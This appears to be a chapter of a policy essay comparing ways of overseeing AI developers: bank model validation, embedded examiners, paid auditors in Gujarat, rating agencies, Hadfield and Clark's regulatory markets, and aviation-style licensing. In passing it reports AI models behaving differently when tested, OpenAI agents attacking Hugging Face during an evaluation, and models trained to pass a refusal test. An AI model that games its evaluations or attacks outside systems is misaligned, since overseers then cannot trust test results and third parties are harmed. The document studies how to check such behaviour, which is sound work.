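A regulator can try to improve the evaluations themselves by using more than one source. Danielsson and Uthemann recommend that authorities run analytical systems from several vendors, trained on different data, because a single shared system could hide a weakness until a crisis exposed it. Similarly, Anthropic could have a competitor's models repeat the ratings in its research index. Agreement would be mildly reassuring, although the ratings wouldn't be fully independent, as was also true of the answers from the four language models Pinter consulted.

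### Independent validation

American bank supervisors want people who didn't build a model to check it. Their 2011 guidance, written after the financial crisis, asked for independent review of a model's design, ongoing monitoring and a comparison of its outputs with actual outcomes. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, joined the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation in replacing this guidance on 17 April 2026.

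The new guidance, announced in the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), excludes generative AI, which produces text and other content, and agentic AI, which can act on its own. The only stated reason is that these models are "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance sets no enforceable standards even for the models it covers, and the agencies expect it to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

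*AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (Aldridge and Krawciw, 2026) explains more fully why such guidance fits these systems badly. Validation assumes that a model will behave much the same until the next review, but some AI systems keep changing as firms retrain them. A fund may also depend on another company's language model. If the vendor updates that model, the fund's trading results could change without setting off any alert, because no single component has broken.

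This is a good objection to annual reviews, but it doesn't rule out validation. A language model's parameters stay fixed until somebody changes them, so a bank could validate the model and repeat the validation after each update. Comparing outputs with outcomes is harder, because an AI agent that answers customers or moves money doesn't predict a probability that the bank can later check, as a credit model does.

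Bankers have disagreed about what the omission means. The *American Banker* opinion article *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* argues that the technology is changing too fast for any fixed framework, but that banks still need to govern it. Another article in the publication, *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, complains that bankers have to resolve many of their concerns themselves.

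Without waiting for new guidance, examiners were asking banks by October what limits they put on AI agents and how they could shut the agents down, according to Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026). The National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* reports that on 4 November the OCC issued a framework for examining banks' use of generative and agentic AI. It covers areas such as human approval for important decisions and records that would let a bank reconstruct what an AI agent did. The framework creates no new requirements for banks and doesn't apply to AI developers.

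Developers could adopt independent validation without waiting for a regulator like those that oversee banks, but the German evidence suggests it might not help much. German supervisors examined each bank's risk model before approving it, and banks had to validate their models every year, but the risk estimates stayed too low through 2012.

The approved models were better than the others at predicting which borrowers would default. A validator who checked only how well a model ranked borrowers by risk could therefore approve one that underestimated every borrower's risk. Similarly, an AI evaluation might correctly find that one model is more dangerous than another but be wrong about whether either is safe enough to release.

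### Resident examiners and embedded evaluators

Some examiners work on the premises of the largest American banks all year. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for outside evaluators to be embedded in AI companies in a similar way. Anthropic committed to this, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

Unlike an outsider testing a finished model, someone inside the company could learn about evaluations that the developer ran but didn't report, and ask why it changed a test after seeing the results. A resident bank examiner might similarly notice a change in a risk model before it led to losses.

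But resident examiners have missed such changes. In January 2012 an investment unit at JPMorgan adopted a new value-at-risk model that roughly halved its reported risk. The unit later lost about $6.2 billion in the "London Whale" affair. The OCC had about 65 examiners at the bank, but a US Senate investigation found in 2013 that the agency had failed to question the new model or notice that regular reports were missing.

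Examiners may also become too close to the banks they supervise. In 2009 David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, interviewed staff of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York about its supervision before the crisis. He reported that staff deferred too much to banks and were reluctant to speak up. Carmen Segarra, who examined Goldman Sachs for the New York Fed, later said it had fired her for refusing to soften a finding about the bank's conflict-of-interest policy. The New York Fed denied this, and a court dismissed her lawsuit on legal grounds without deciding whether she was right.

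These cases don't show how common the problem is. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) has a better basis for comparison, because federal and state supervisors take turns examining many American banks on a fixed schedule. Federal supervisors downgraded banks almost twice as often as state supervisors did under the same rating system. This suggests that an examiner's employer affects her judgement, but it doesn't isolate the effect of working inside a bank.

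Close supervision can still be worthwhile. Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser found in *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (2020) that banks that received more attention from supervisors had safer loans and did not grow more slowly or earn less.

Agencies can move examiners between banks so that they don't become too attached to one. This would be harder with AI, because there are only a few leading developers and an evaluator may hope to work for one of them. Bank examiners also work for a public agency that has the legal power to demand records and impose penalties. Embedded evaluators would be there at the company's invitation unless a law gave them a right to stay. If the company could choose them, pay them or approve what they published, they would have much the same conflict of interest as auditors have when the firm they audit chooses and pays them.

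Even a fully independent evaluator might not have understood the unauthorised traffic of May 2026 any better than OpenAI's engineers did, but she would have had less reason to assume it was harmless and could have asked for the audit before July.

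## Paid auditors and licensed private regulators

An auditor paid by the firms she audits can lose business by telling the truth. If she reports that a factory pollutes too much, the factory can hire someone else next year. A credit rating agency has the same conflict of interest when a company pays it to judge how likely the company is to repay its debts. It is hard to measure how much this conflict affects reports, because someone has to find out independently what the auditor should have reported.

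### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, measured it in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996 the state had required its more polluting factories to submit an audit every year. Each factory chose and paid an auditor, who visited three times, measured pollutants in the air and water, and sent a report to the state's pollution board.

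The scheme had strict safeguards on paper. The board recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and auditors could lose their certification for filing false reports. But factories said they paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind in the study, cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

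The experiment covered 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat. Duflo and colleagues put about half of them, chosen at random, under new rules for two years. They randomly assigned an auditor to each of these factories and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineers from independent colleges then repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning. In the second year, pay also depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

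Under the old rules, auditors reported that 73% of factories had readings between 75% and 100% of the legal limit for suspended particulate matter, which includes soot and dust. When engineers repeated the measurements, only 19% of factories fell in that range. Auditors found 7% of factories above the limit, and the engineers found 59%. The factories' actual emissions were much more spread out than the auditors reported, so the cluster of readings just below the limit can't be explained by factories saving money by cleaning their smoke no more than the law requires.

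Across all the pollutants, auditors under the old rules falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new rules reduced such false reports by about 80%. Auditors who worked under both sets of rules at once reported higher pollution at the factories under the new rules, so the improvement didn't come only from attracting more honest auditors.

Average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest factories. These risked the most from an accurate report, because the board kept its harshest penalties for large violations. In the year before the experiment, about 10% of the factories had their utilities cut off at least once as a penalty. Accurate audits might achieve less where the regulator seldom acts on them.

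The new rules didn't end false reporting. Auditors still reported 39% of factories as just within the limit for particulate matter, while the repeated measurements put only 14% there. Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes together, so the experiment can't show which mattered most. They argue that each change depends on the others. If nobody repeated the measurements, a factory could undo the effect of higher pay with a bribe. Repeated measurements would do little if auditors still needed a reputation for leniency to find clients. And an auditor assigned at random would still skip measurements if the fee didn't cover them.

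### Competition between rating agencies

The market for credit ratings has the same conflict of interest, but on a much larger scale. An agency grades a borrower's debt, with AAA for the safest. Investors originally paid for these grades. In the 1930s American regulators began to rely on them, for instance by forbidding banks to buy debt with a low rating. In the 1970s the agencies began to charge borrowers instead of investors. The legal scholar Frank Partnoy says borrowers are buying a "regulatory license", because without the right grade they cannot sell their debt to many banks and funds. The grade is therefore valuable to the borrower even if investors think it is wrong.

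For decades two agencies, Moody's and Standard & Poor's, dominated credit rating, and politicians called for more competition. Competition increased when a third agency, Fitch, became a serious rival. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, used Fitch's growth to study how competition affects ratings. They found that the two older agencies began to give higher grades, and that their grades corresponded less closely to the returns investors demanded for holding the debt and became worse at predicting default. Fitch's growth was not randomly assigned across borrowers, so something else that happened at the same time may explain part of the decline.

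Competition doesn't always have this effect. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality*, a study of government debt ratings, finds that competition seems to weaken agencies' tendency to inflate ratings to gain market share.

Other studies suggest that who pays a rating agency affects its ratings. Strobl and Xia, whom Duflo and colleagues cite, compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. Baghai and Becker studied what Standard & Poor's did after errors forced it to withdraw some ratings and hurt its reputation. It recovered by issuing more optimistic ratings than its competitors, because borrowers who want a high rating have little use for an agency's reputation for accuracy.

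### How a regulatory market would work

Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark want to use competition among private overseers to regulate AI. Clark worked at OpenAI when they first published the idea and has since moved to Anthropic, and both companies would be regulated under the proposal.

Clark and Hadfield (2020), in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety*, start from the imbalance in resources between governments and technology companies. They note that in 2017 Google's parent company spent $16.5 billion on research and development, while the US National Science Foundation's entire budget was about $6 billion. Governments can't easily outbid such companies for engineers. But if people could make money by inventing better ways to oversee AI, investors might pay for the work and engineers might quit AI companies to do it.

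In a regulatory market, the government first decides what result it wants, either as a number, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, or as a principle, such as keeping the public confident in road safety. It then licenses several private regulators that can show their methods achieve this result, and requires every firm in the industry to hire one of them. Each firm chooses its regulator and may switch later. The private regulator sets requirements for its clients, inspects them, and can fine them if the government has authorised it to. The government checks the results among each regulator's clients and can suspend, restrict or revoke the licence of a regulator that falls short.

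A private regulator would therefore do more than the auditors in Gujarat, who only checked whether factories met limits that the state had set. It would also invent the methods for reaching the government's goal.

Clark and Hadfield use the example of commercial drones, which use AI to recognise images. An attacker can fool such a system by making tiny changes to an image. In a well-known demonstration, researchers slightly altered a photograph of a panda, and the software classified it as a gibbon with near-total confidence.

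Suppose the government allows at most one successful attack of this kind per 10,000 flights. To get a licence, a private regulator has to show that drones can meet this limit with its methods. A delivery company then signs a contract with the regulator. The regulator might help the company train its software on altered images, and test it with kinds of attack it has kept secret from the company. If the software fails, the regulator can keep the drones on the ground until the company fixes it.

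Training on altered images is expensive and can make a drone worse at its ordinary work. Clark and Hadfield expect private regulators to compete by reducing both the expense and the loss in performance. If one of them finds a cheaper method that still meets the limit, delivery companies will switch to that regulator. The government could make switching easier by requiring a regulator to hand over its tests and results when a client leaves. It could also limit each regulator's market share so that none becomes dominant.

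The government would check the results partly by attacking the drones itself. If one regulator's clients make a million flights a year, the limit allows 100 successful attacks. A count of 200 would be very hard to explain as bad luck, but this check works only if somebody notices the attacks.

Clark and Hadfield also suggest the industry could start such a scheme without waiting for a law. Drone companies could form a consortium to approve private regulators, and a public agency could take over that role later.

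The later versions keep this structure but change the argument for it. Hadfield and Clark (2023), in *Regulatory Markets*, say that existing approaches to AI have two weaknesses. Legislatures and regulators lack the technical knowledge to turn public demands into workable rules. Industry has that knowledge, but when it writes the rules, nobody accountable to voters decides how much safety or fairness is enough. In a regulatory market, governments would make that decision and private regulators would do the technical work.

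*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) also describes how the market could cross borders. It imagines seven private regulators that check whether facial recognition works equally well for different groups of people. Three inspect the training data, three run statistical tests on the system in use, and one asks panels of people to judge. A country that distrusts the panels can refuse to license the seventh, while another country can refuse the three that look only at training data. A company can sell in both countries if it hires a regulator that both accept, so the countries don't have to agree on a common standard. A poorer country can also save money by accepting regulators that richer countries have already checked. But if every country relies on others to check the regulators, too little checking gets done, as Clark and Hadfield acknowledged in 2020.

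The 2026 version also replaces the detailed drone example with a more dangerous one, in which someone might use a leading AI model to make a biological weapon. Developers would have to hire a licensed company for red teaming, which means trying to get a model to do what it shouldn't. A government-appointed group of experts would decide which companies to license. At first, the experts would apply only a general principle, that the company's tests should warrant "high confidence" that a model gives terrorists no significant help beyond what they could already do. They would work out more specific requirements as they learned.

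### Whether competition would lower standards

Hadfield and Clark say that private regulators would compete only on cost and efficiency, not on how well they achieve public goals, because each must achieve those goals to keep its licence. This depends on the government noticing when a regulator falls short. If it can't, a regulator can save its clients money by doing less for safety, which gives clients a reason to choose it. This is the problem in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, with low cost as the task that is easy to measure.

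Gujarat's original scheme was uncomfortably similar to a regulatory market. The state certified competing auditors, required factories to hire one of them, and could withdraw certification. The scheme lacked the routine check on results that Hadfield and Clark consider essential. The experiment added checks, but it also took away the factories' right to choose their auditor. A regulatory market has to keep that right if regulators are to win clients with better methods.

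The two ideas could be combined by letting developers choose the private regulator whose methods they follow, while the government assigns and pays a separate auditor to check the results. The Gujarat experiment supports only the auditing part of this arrangement, and only for results that an auditor can measure.

American law had long shielded credit rating agencies from lawsuits over inaccurate ratings, and in 2006 Congress barred their regulator from interfering with their rating methods. Clark and Hadfield conclude from this history that without strong oversight, private regulators may "compete" only by lowering their standards.

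Clark and Hadfield think medical devices offer a more hopeful example. Since 2017 a manufacturer has been able to hire one private auditor whose report satisfies regulators in Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States. Public officials watch some audits to check that the auditors do them properly. By August 2018 there were 14 auditing organisations, and the number of manufacturers taking part had grown from 222 to 2,711. Clark and Hadfield think an auditor would find it harder to win over five governments than one, but they also said it was too early to judge how well the scheme worked. Its popularity with manufacturers doesn't show that it works well, since factories in Gujarat might also have been happy with cheap audits.

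Licensing several regulators doesn't guarantee that they will compete, as legal services in England and Wales show. A 2007 law created a public board to approve the bodies that regulate lawyers, and the board has approved nine. Each mostly regulates one profession, so a solicitor who preferred another regulator would have to qualify in a different profession. New kinds of legal business did well, but the regulators mostly kept their old methods. Clark and Hadfield blame the difficulty of switching regulators, which they think a better design would have reduced. The case is evidence that competition between regulators is hard to create, but it provides little evidence of how competition would affect standards.

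### Checking for rare disasters

The government can count attacks on drones because there would be many, but it can't judge a regulator of bioweapon risk this way. Suppose a careful regulator's clients have a 1% chance each year of causing a disaster, and a careless regulator's clients have a 2% chance. After ten years, the careful regulator has about a 90% chance of a clean record, and the careless one still has about an 82% chance. A government that waited for a disaster before revoking a licence would usually have no reason to prefer one regulator to the other until a disaster had already happened.

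Hadfield and Clark avoid this by having experts judge the regulators' tests instead of counting disasters. This is sensible, but it gives up much of what was supposed to make the scheme easy for governments, which could have set a result and left the methods to others. They would now have to decide whether a method would reveal a danger that nobody has yet seen, which takes expertise they lack. Hadfield and Clark accept that governments would have to hire more technical experts, but hope that supervising a few private regulators would take fewer of them than supervising every firm.

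Repeating a random sample of tests, as the engineers did in Gujarat, could still reveal that a private regulator had invented its results or left out the bad ones. But if a test misses a danger, the government's auditor will miss it too when repeating that test.

The economist David Rahman, whose work Duflo and colleagues mention, proposes a different check, in which a principal sometimes secretly changes what the agent is supposed to monitor to see whether the agent reports it. A government could give a private regulator a model in which researchers had deliberately hidden a flaw. If the regulator missed many such flaws, the government could revoke its licence before anything went wrong in the real world. A regulator that found the planted flaws might still miss real ones, which may be harder to find than those researchers know how to make.

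Revoking a licence may also be difficult. Clark and Hadfield note that American regulators could hardly withdraw the rating agencies' approved status, because so many other rules depended on their ratings. AI presents a further difficulty because very few companies build the most advanced models. Suppose six developers are split equally among three private regulators, and the government has capped each regulator's share of the market at a third. If the government revokes one licence, two developers lose their regulator, and neither of the other regulators may take them on. The government must then relax the cap, stop two developers from operating, or leave the bad regulator in place. The other regulators also have reason to be cautious, because losing one client would cost each of them half its income.

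Hadfield and Clark admit that competition will be hard to sustain if only two or three companies develop a type of AI. They suggest that competitors could report one another's cheating, and that selling to clients in many countries would allow more regulators to survive. Selling in more countries would help with facial recognition, which many companies sell, but much less with the most advanced models, because the same few developers supply everyone.

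### Audit laws and the White House accord

American lawmakers have taken up parts of this idea. California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, came closest to a regulatory market. It would have let the state's attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models, and withdraw that approval. Certification would have been voluntary, but developers of certified models would have had some protection from lawsuits over injuries those models caused. Each developer would have chosen its own certifier and presumably paid for the service.

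This would have combined the attorney general's checks with the rating agencies' conflict of interest. The legal protection would also have worked much like Partnoy's regulatory license, since a developer would have had a reason to buy a certificate even if it provided little information about safety.

Another Californian bill, AB 1405, would in its 2025 version require AI auditors to enrol with the state before doing certain audits, and would let the public report misconduct. A register lets the state exclude dishonest auditors, but only after somebody discovers the dishonesty. It also doesn't determine who appoints or pays an auditor.

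Illinois's SB 315 provides for audits from 2028, and the FRONTIER Act is a federal proposal. Requiring audits isn't enough to make them honest. Gujarat's factories had been required to have audits since 1996, and dishonest auditing persisted. Whether an audit law will work depends on who appoints the auditor, where the fee comes from and whether anyone repeats the tests.

The federal government has meanwhile relied on a promise by technology companies to police themselves. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord on AI. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*. Trump said he would name someone to oversee the accord.

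The accord is voluntary and has no legal force. A company that replaced a critical auditor with a friendlier one might suffer bad publicity, but nobody could penalise it under the accord. The overseer would depend on the companies' cooperation to check an auditor's work, unless a law let him demand their records. The accord is weaker than Gujarat's original scheme, in which the state could at least decertify an auditor or close a factory.

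### Regulatory capture

A regulator is captured when it comes to serve the industry it oversees. Bribery can cause this, but people more often worry about subtler causes, such as lobbying, friendships, hopes of a future job and dependence on the industry for information.

Most people who understand the most advanced AI models work, or used to work, for the companies that build them. Hadfield and Clark mention that Beth Barnes, who founded METR, had worked at OpenAI. So had Paul Christiano, who later became head of AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute. This doesn't show that either of them favoured OpenAI, and METR has published findings that were awkward for the company. But private regulators, public agencies and developers would all hire from the same small group, so the worry that embedded evaluators may hope for a job at a developer applies to regulators' staff too.

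Hadfield and Clark see the movement of experts out of AI companies as an advantage. In 2020 they suggested that OpenAI's safety team could become a separate business that sold its services as a private regulator. Its members would know where to look for problems, but they would also be judging former colleagues, perhaps with methods they had developed together. The government could refuse to let them regulate OpenAI for some years, but with so few developers in the industry, this would exclude them from a large part of the market.

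Developers can also influence the standards auditors apply. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) writes many technical standards through committees of experts, most of whom work for companies that will use the standards. Large companies can afford full-time standards staff, while small firms and public interest groups usually can't. Under the ISO's management standard for AI, published in 2023, a business sets its own objectives, such as fairness, and documents how it pursues them. An honest auditor could therefore confirm that a developer had followed the standard even if the developer's objectives were far too modest.

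More specific standards are easier to audit. Hadfield and Clark describe a Chinese standard that requires a chatbot to refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should refuse and at most 5% of a set it should answer. An auditor can repeat that test quickly. But a developer can train its model to pass the test, and Hadfield and Clark say the effect on the systems' quality is unknown.

Hadfield and Clark reply that conventional agencies get captured too, so it would be unfair to compare private regulators with an ideal agency. American aviation provides some support. Clark and Hadfield cite a 2012 government investigation that found Federal Aviation Administration managers had overruled their own staff's attempts to hold Boeing to account. English lawyers regulated themselves before the 2007 reform, and an official review found that their professions were run "by producers largely on behalf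 of producers".

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks public ownership guarantees independence. It is less persuasive as a defence of the whole scheme, because a regulatory market still needs a public agency to license the private regulators and check their work, and developers can lobby that agency as before. Developers can also put pressure on the private regulators, who, unlike civil servants, depend on them for income.

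On the other hand, public agencies depend on politicians for their budgets, and Hadfield and Clark point out that fees from the regulated firms would pay for at least part of the work. Random assignment and a central fund could preserve this advantage if every developer had to pay into the fund and none could decide which auditor received the money. Gujarat's factories had already gone to court to get rid of the old audits, but the experiment there doesn't show whether an industry would lobby against honest audits it had to pay for, because Duflo and colleagues raised the money for the fund themselves.

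## Markets or aircraft as the model for AI regulation

A regulatory market does not specify what the regulators should check. They could approve a model before anyone uses it, as an aviation authority approves an aircraft, or watch what developers and their models do afterwards, as a bank supervisor watches banks. In the summer of 2026, a public argument in the United States was partly about which comparison to use.

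### Amodei's proposal

Anthropic had mostly supported laws that made developers disclose their safety procedures and test results. In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for stricter laws. He thought that such laws might well have aimed at the wrong risks if they had been written in 2023 or 2024, but that the risks had since become clear. His main evidence was Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities.

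He wrote that the best analogy for AI at this stage is with cars, aircraft or drugs, which are essential to the economy but can kill many people if badly designed or operated. He wants rules modelled on those of agencies like the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Qualified outsiders would test the most powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block or reverse a release. Either a public agency or licensed private organisations could do the testing, so his proposal is compatible with Hadfield and Clark's.

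Amodei's three examples don't all lead to the same rule. A new airliner design needs the FAA's approval before it carries passengers, and a new drug needs approval before anyone sells it. But American car makers certify their own cars as meeting federal safety standards, and the government mostly steps in later, by testing cars already on sale and ordering recalls. A rule modeled on car regulation could let AI developers keep testing their own models, as long as the government set the standards and could order a recall.

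He also criticises drug regulation in the same essay. A drug typically takes seven or eight years to get through the American or European system, and he fears that AI will help design more drugs than regulators can handle. He can want faster approval for drugs and a new approval process for AI without contradiction, because he thinks AI is more dangerous than drugs. But he gives a good account of how an approval agency can become a bottleneck.

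The detailed framework that Anthropic published with the essay also borrows from financial regulation. Anthropic's summary, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, says that an independent evaluator would review the developer's own tests and risk reports and publish the result. This is closer to an audit than to a test flight. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that developers would also publish a risk report at least every six months and report serious incidents within 15 days. Anthropic proposes a system for rating and assigning evaluators so that developers can't choose the most lenient one, much as Duflo and colleagues assigned auditors in Gujarat. The main thing the framework takes from aviation is the power to keep a product off the market.

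Amodei expects the comparison may have to change, because the most powerful AI systems might come to resemble nuclear materials that someone could turn into weapons, and would then need stricter rules. He doesn't say how a government would know when that point had come.

### "A DMV for AI"

David Sacks, an investor who used to advise President Trump on AI, said in August that an AI agency would be a "DMV for AI". Departments of Motor Vehicles license drivers and register cars in many American states, and are notorious for their queues. According to Kahn (2026), *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*, Sacks argues that models would wait a long time for approval and that the United States would be at a disadvantage to China, which wouldn't adopt the same limits. He also thinks AI is "too powerful to centralize", and accuses Anthropic of using fear to obtain rules that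 only Anthropic could easily follow.

Kahn, who edits *Fortune*'s AI coverage, answers that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety rules. Large chains probably comply more easily than small restaurants, but the public is still better off with the rules. Similarly, he notes that most people support licensing drivers and inspecting cars. On China, he notes that its rules on labelling AI-generated content are already stricter than America's, and that the United States won the Cold War while strictly regulating nuclear material.

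This is a good answer to the claim that regulation always destroys competition, but it helps less with the queue. A slow inspection delays one restaurant and leaves thousands of others open, but only a few companies build the most advanced models. Suppose an agency can test 10 models a year and developers submit 12. After three years, six models are waiting, and a new submission waits about seven months for its test to begin. By then its developer may have finished a better model. The agency could hire more testers or exempt small updates, but exempting updates would require it to decide how much a model can change before it counts as new. China's labelling rules don't address the concern about speed either, because a developer can add a label without waiting for anyone's permission.

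Amodei answers the charge of self-interest by saying that Anthropic tries to support rules that slow down the leading companies and spare smaller ones. The framework fits this description because it covers only models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, from developers that earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI research and development. These thresholds protect start-ups, but not a company about to become a serious rival.

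Sacks's worry about centralised power applies to any government that can block a model. Amodei would limit that power to the four dangers and add protections against political favouritism. But the government might still intervene without an agency. According to Kahn's newsletter, the Trump administration temporarily restricted foreign access to Fable 5, another Anthropic model, in June.

### What each kind of regulator examines

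Aviation licensing, auditing and financial supervision look at different things, so each is blind to different failures.

| | Aviation licensing | Audit | Financial supervision |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it examines | A product before use | A firm's statements | Firms' continuing conduct and the links between them |
| What the regulator needs | Tests that represent later use | The records behind the statements | Regular, comparable data from many firms |
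| AI failures it would tend to miss | Behaviour that appears only in use or among other systems | Dangers the developer doesn't know about | A sudden disaster with no earlier warning |

Engineers can bend a wing until it breaks, and the wing responds the same way whether or not it is being tested. Testers can't count on this with AI models, as Apollo's difficulties with Claude Opus 4.6 showed. Even in aviation, tests before use aren't enough. The FAA approved Boeing's 737 MAX after leaving much of the assessment to Boeing's own staff. The aircraft had software that could push its nose down in response to a single faulty sensor, and 346 people died in two crashes in 2018 and 2019. Regulators then grounded every 737 MAX in the world. They could do this because they knew which airlines had them, but nobody knows where all the copies of a downloaded AI model are.

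A rule about release can also come too late. OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation, so a test required before a model goes on sale would not have prevented the attack. The FAA deals with the equivalent risk by requiring special permission for experimental flights. A government following aviation closely would license dangerous AI experiments as well as finished models.

An auditor who checked OpenAI's statements in May 2026 could not have found a danger that the company itself had yet to recognise.

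Bank supervisors collect figures on what banks owe one another, because a sound bank can fail when another bank doesn't repay it. An AI supervisor would similarly need to know which hospitals and banks rely on which models, and what their AI agents buy, sell or request from each other. But this information wouldn't reveal a terrorist asking a chatbot for help with a virus.

### A model that passes its tests

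Suppose 100 hospitals each use 10 pallets of saline a week, and one factory makes exactly the 1,000 pallets they need. At 80 of the hospitals, an AI agent places the orders, and all 80 agents run on the same model. Staff at the other 20 order by hand. If orders exceed supply, the factory's software divides the saline in proportion to each hospital's order.

One week a lorry breaks down and a few deliveries arrive late. The agents treat this as a sign of a coming shortage and order 15 pallets each, as a careful human buyer might. Orders now total 1,400 pallets, so the factory's software fills about 71% of each one. The hospitals with agents get 10.7 pallets each and the others get 7.1. The agents take the cut as proof of a shortage and order 30 pallets each the following week. Their hospitals get 11.5, while those that order by hand get 3.8 and have to postpone operations, even though the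 factory has made enough saline for everybody throughout.

Under a product-licensing regime, an evaluator would have tested the model for Amodei's four dangers, and the model would have passed. It would probably have passed a broader test too, since ordering a little extra after a late delivery is sensible for any one hospital. The evaluator could have found the problem in advance only by running many copies of the model against a supplier that rations in this way.

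After the operations are postponed, Amodei's version of the regime couldn't withdraw the model, because he limits the power to block models to the four dangers. A licensing agency with wider powers could investigate, as crash investigators do, and require the developer to stop the agents from ordering much more than their hospitals use, which would work here. But if the 80 agents ran on models from five developers, the agency would be looking at five products that had each done something reasonable, and it might not find a defect in any of them. It also couldn't just suspend the models, because 80 hospitals would have to find another way to order their supplies.

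A market supervisor would have allowed the model to be used without testing it first. Suppose she requires large medical suppliers to report their orders and deliveries every week. After the first bad week, she sees that orders have risen by 40% although production hasn't changed, and that the whole increase comes from hospitals with AI agents. She can tell the factory to ration supplies based on what each hospital used last month, so that every hospital gets its 10 pallets again. She can do this without understanding the model or deciding who was at fault.

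This depends on somebody thinking to collect weekly figures on saline. If the supervisor had asked only for annual reports, she would have learned about the shortage from the newspapers. If the same model had instead helped one user make a dangerous virus, her first evidence might have been the outbreak, whereas a release test would have had a chance of catching the problem beforehand.

### How much the choice of comparison matters

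Matthijs Maas's *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors* (Institute for Law & AI, 2023) collects 55 comparisons for AI and sorts them by whether they concern what AI is, how it works, how people relate to it, what they use it for, or what side effects it has. They range from brains and aliens to electricity and nuclear weapons, and include several that economists and regulators favour. Calling AI an agent draws attention to incentives and incomplete contracts, while calling it a complex adaptive system draws attention to sudden, unpredictable failures. Calling it a product suggests regulating it under product safety law, which Maas warns may overlook dangers during development and harms to people's rights that don't look like ordinary consumer harms.

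He argues that metaphors influence policy by affecting what inventors and investors try to build, which academics study the results, which problems reach politicians, what remedies politicians consider, and how legislators and courts treat the technology.

Most of Maas's evidence is historical. For instance, the American military came to describe the internet as a "domain" of conflict like land, sea, air and space, and according to Maas this supported the creation of US Cyber Command. But generals who wanted a new command would also have had reason to adopt a metaphor that justified one. In the 2026 dispute, Amodei and Sacks may likewise have picked comparisons to suit remedies they already wanted. Anthropic had supported regulation for years before Amodei compared AI to aircraft, and Sacks had long been hostile to Anthropic.

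The influence is easier to see in court, because judges openly reason by analogy. An American law, Section 230, protects websites from liability for what their users post. A chatbot's developer might share some of this protection if a court decided that the chatbot was like a search engine, but could be liable for what the chatbot wrote if the court decided that it produced its own content.

Legal wording can also preserve a comparison after it no longer fits. Maas describes American export controls from the 1990s that covered "high-performance computers" above a set threshold. The term was a proxy for militarily useful machines, but it became a poor one as computers improved. Anthropic's threshold of 10²⁵ calculations could likewise become a poor proxy for dangerous models as developers learn to build them with less computing power. The Decoder reports that Anthropic wants the threshold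 reviewed at least once a year and eventually replaced by measurements of what models can do.

The one experiment on policy preferences that Maas cites is about crime. In 2011 researchers found that most people favoured tougher policing whether they read about crime as a "beast" or as a "virus", but the majority was larger among those who read the "beast" version.

Experiments on AI have had mixed results. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, gave Americans seven or eight pages of articles about language models or recommendation systems. Half of these readers got versions with human-like descriptions, such as models that "think" and "make decisions", and the rest got versions without them. A smaller group read different material. The 815 people in the final sample, including this group, answered questions before and after reading,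 on topics such as who is responsible for harm and whether humans might lose control of AI. The evidence favoured no difference between the two versions on 12 of the 13 measures and was inconclusive on the other.

The smaller group of 97 read articles about catastrophic risks from AI. Afterwards they viewed AI's effect on society more negatively and had less confidence in safety testing, but their views on whether humans might lose control of AI did not clearly change. One of the articles compared AI's potential power to that of nuclear weapons, but it also made arguments, so the experiment can't show whether the comparison had any effect by itself.

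An older experiment, reported in *Collecting the Public Perception of AI and Robot Rights* (2020), did find an effect of wording. People were more sympathetic to certain rights for AI when the text implied them, for example by saying that nobody should be able to turn AI programs off, than when it stated outright that robots should have a right. The question of rights is closer to policy, but the two wordings weren't different metaphors. Neither experiment asked people to choose between rules after reading that AI is like an aircraft or like a market. Even if one had, the answers of survey volunteers might be poor evidence of how officials would choose after spending months on a bill and hearing from lobbyists on every side.

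### Whether large models are agents at all

Amodei and Sacks disagree about how to regulate AI models, but both treat each model as a powerful thing that somebody releases. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (2025), Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues instead compare the models to writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, which let people use what other people know. They think it is a mistake to see the models as independent agents.

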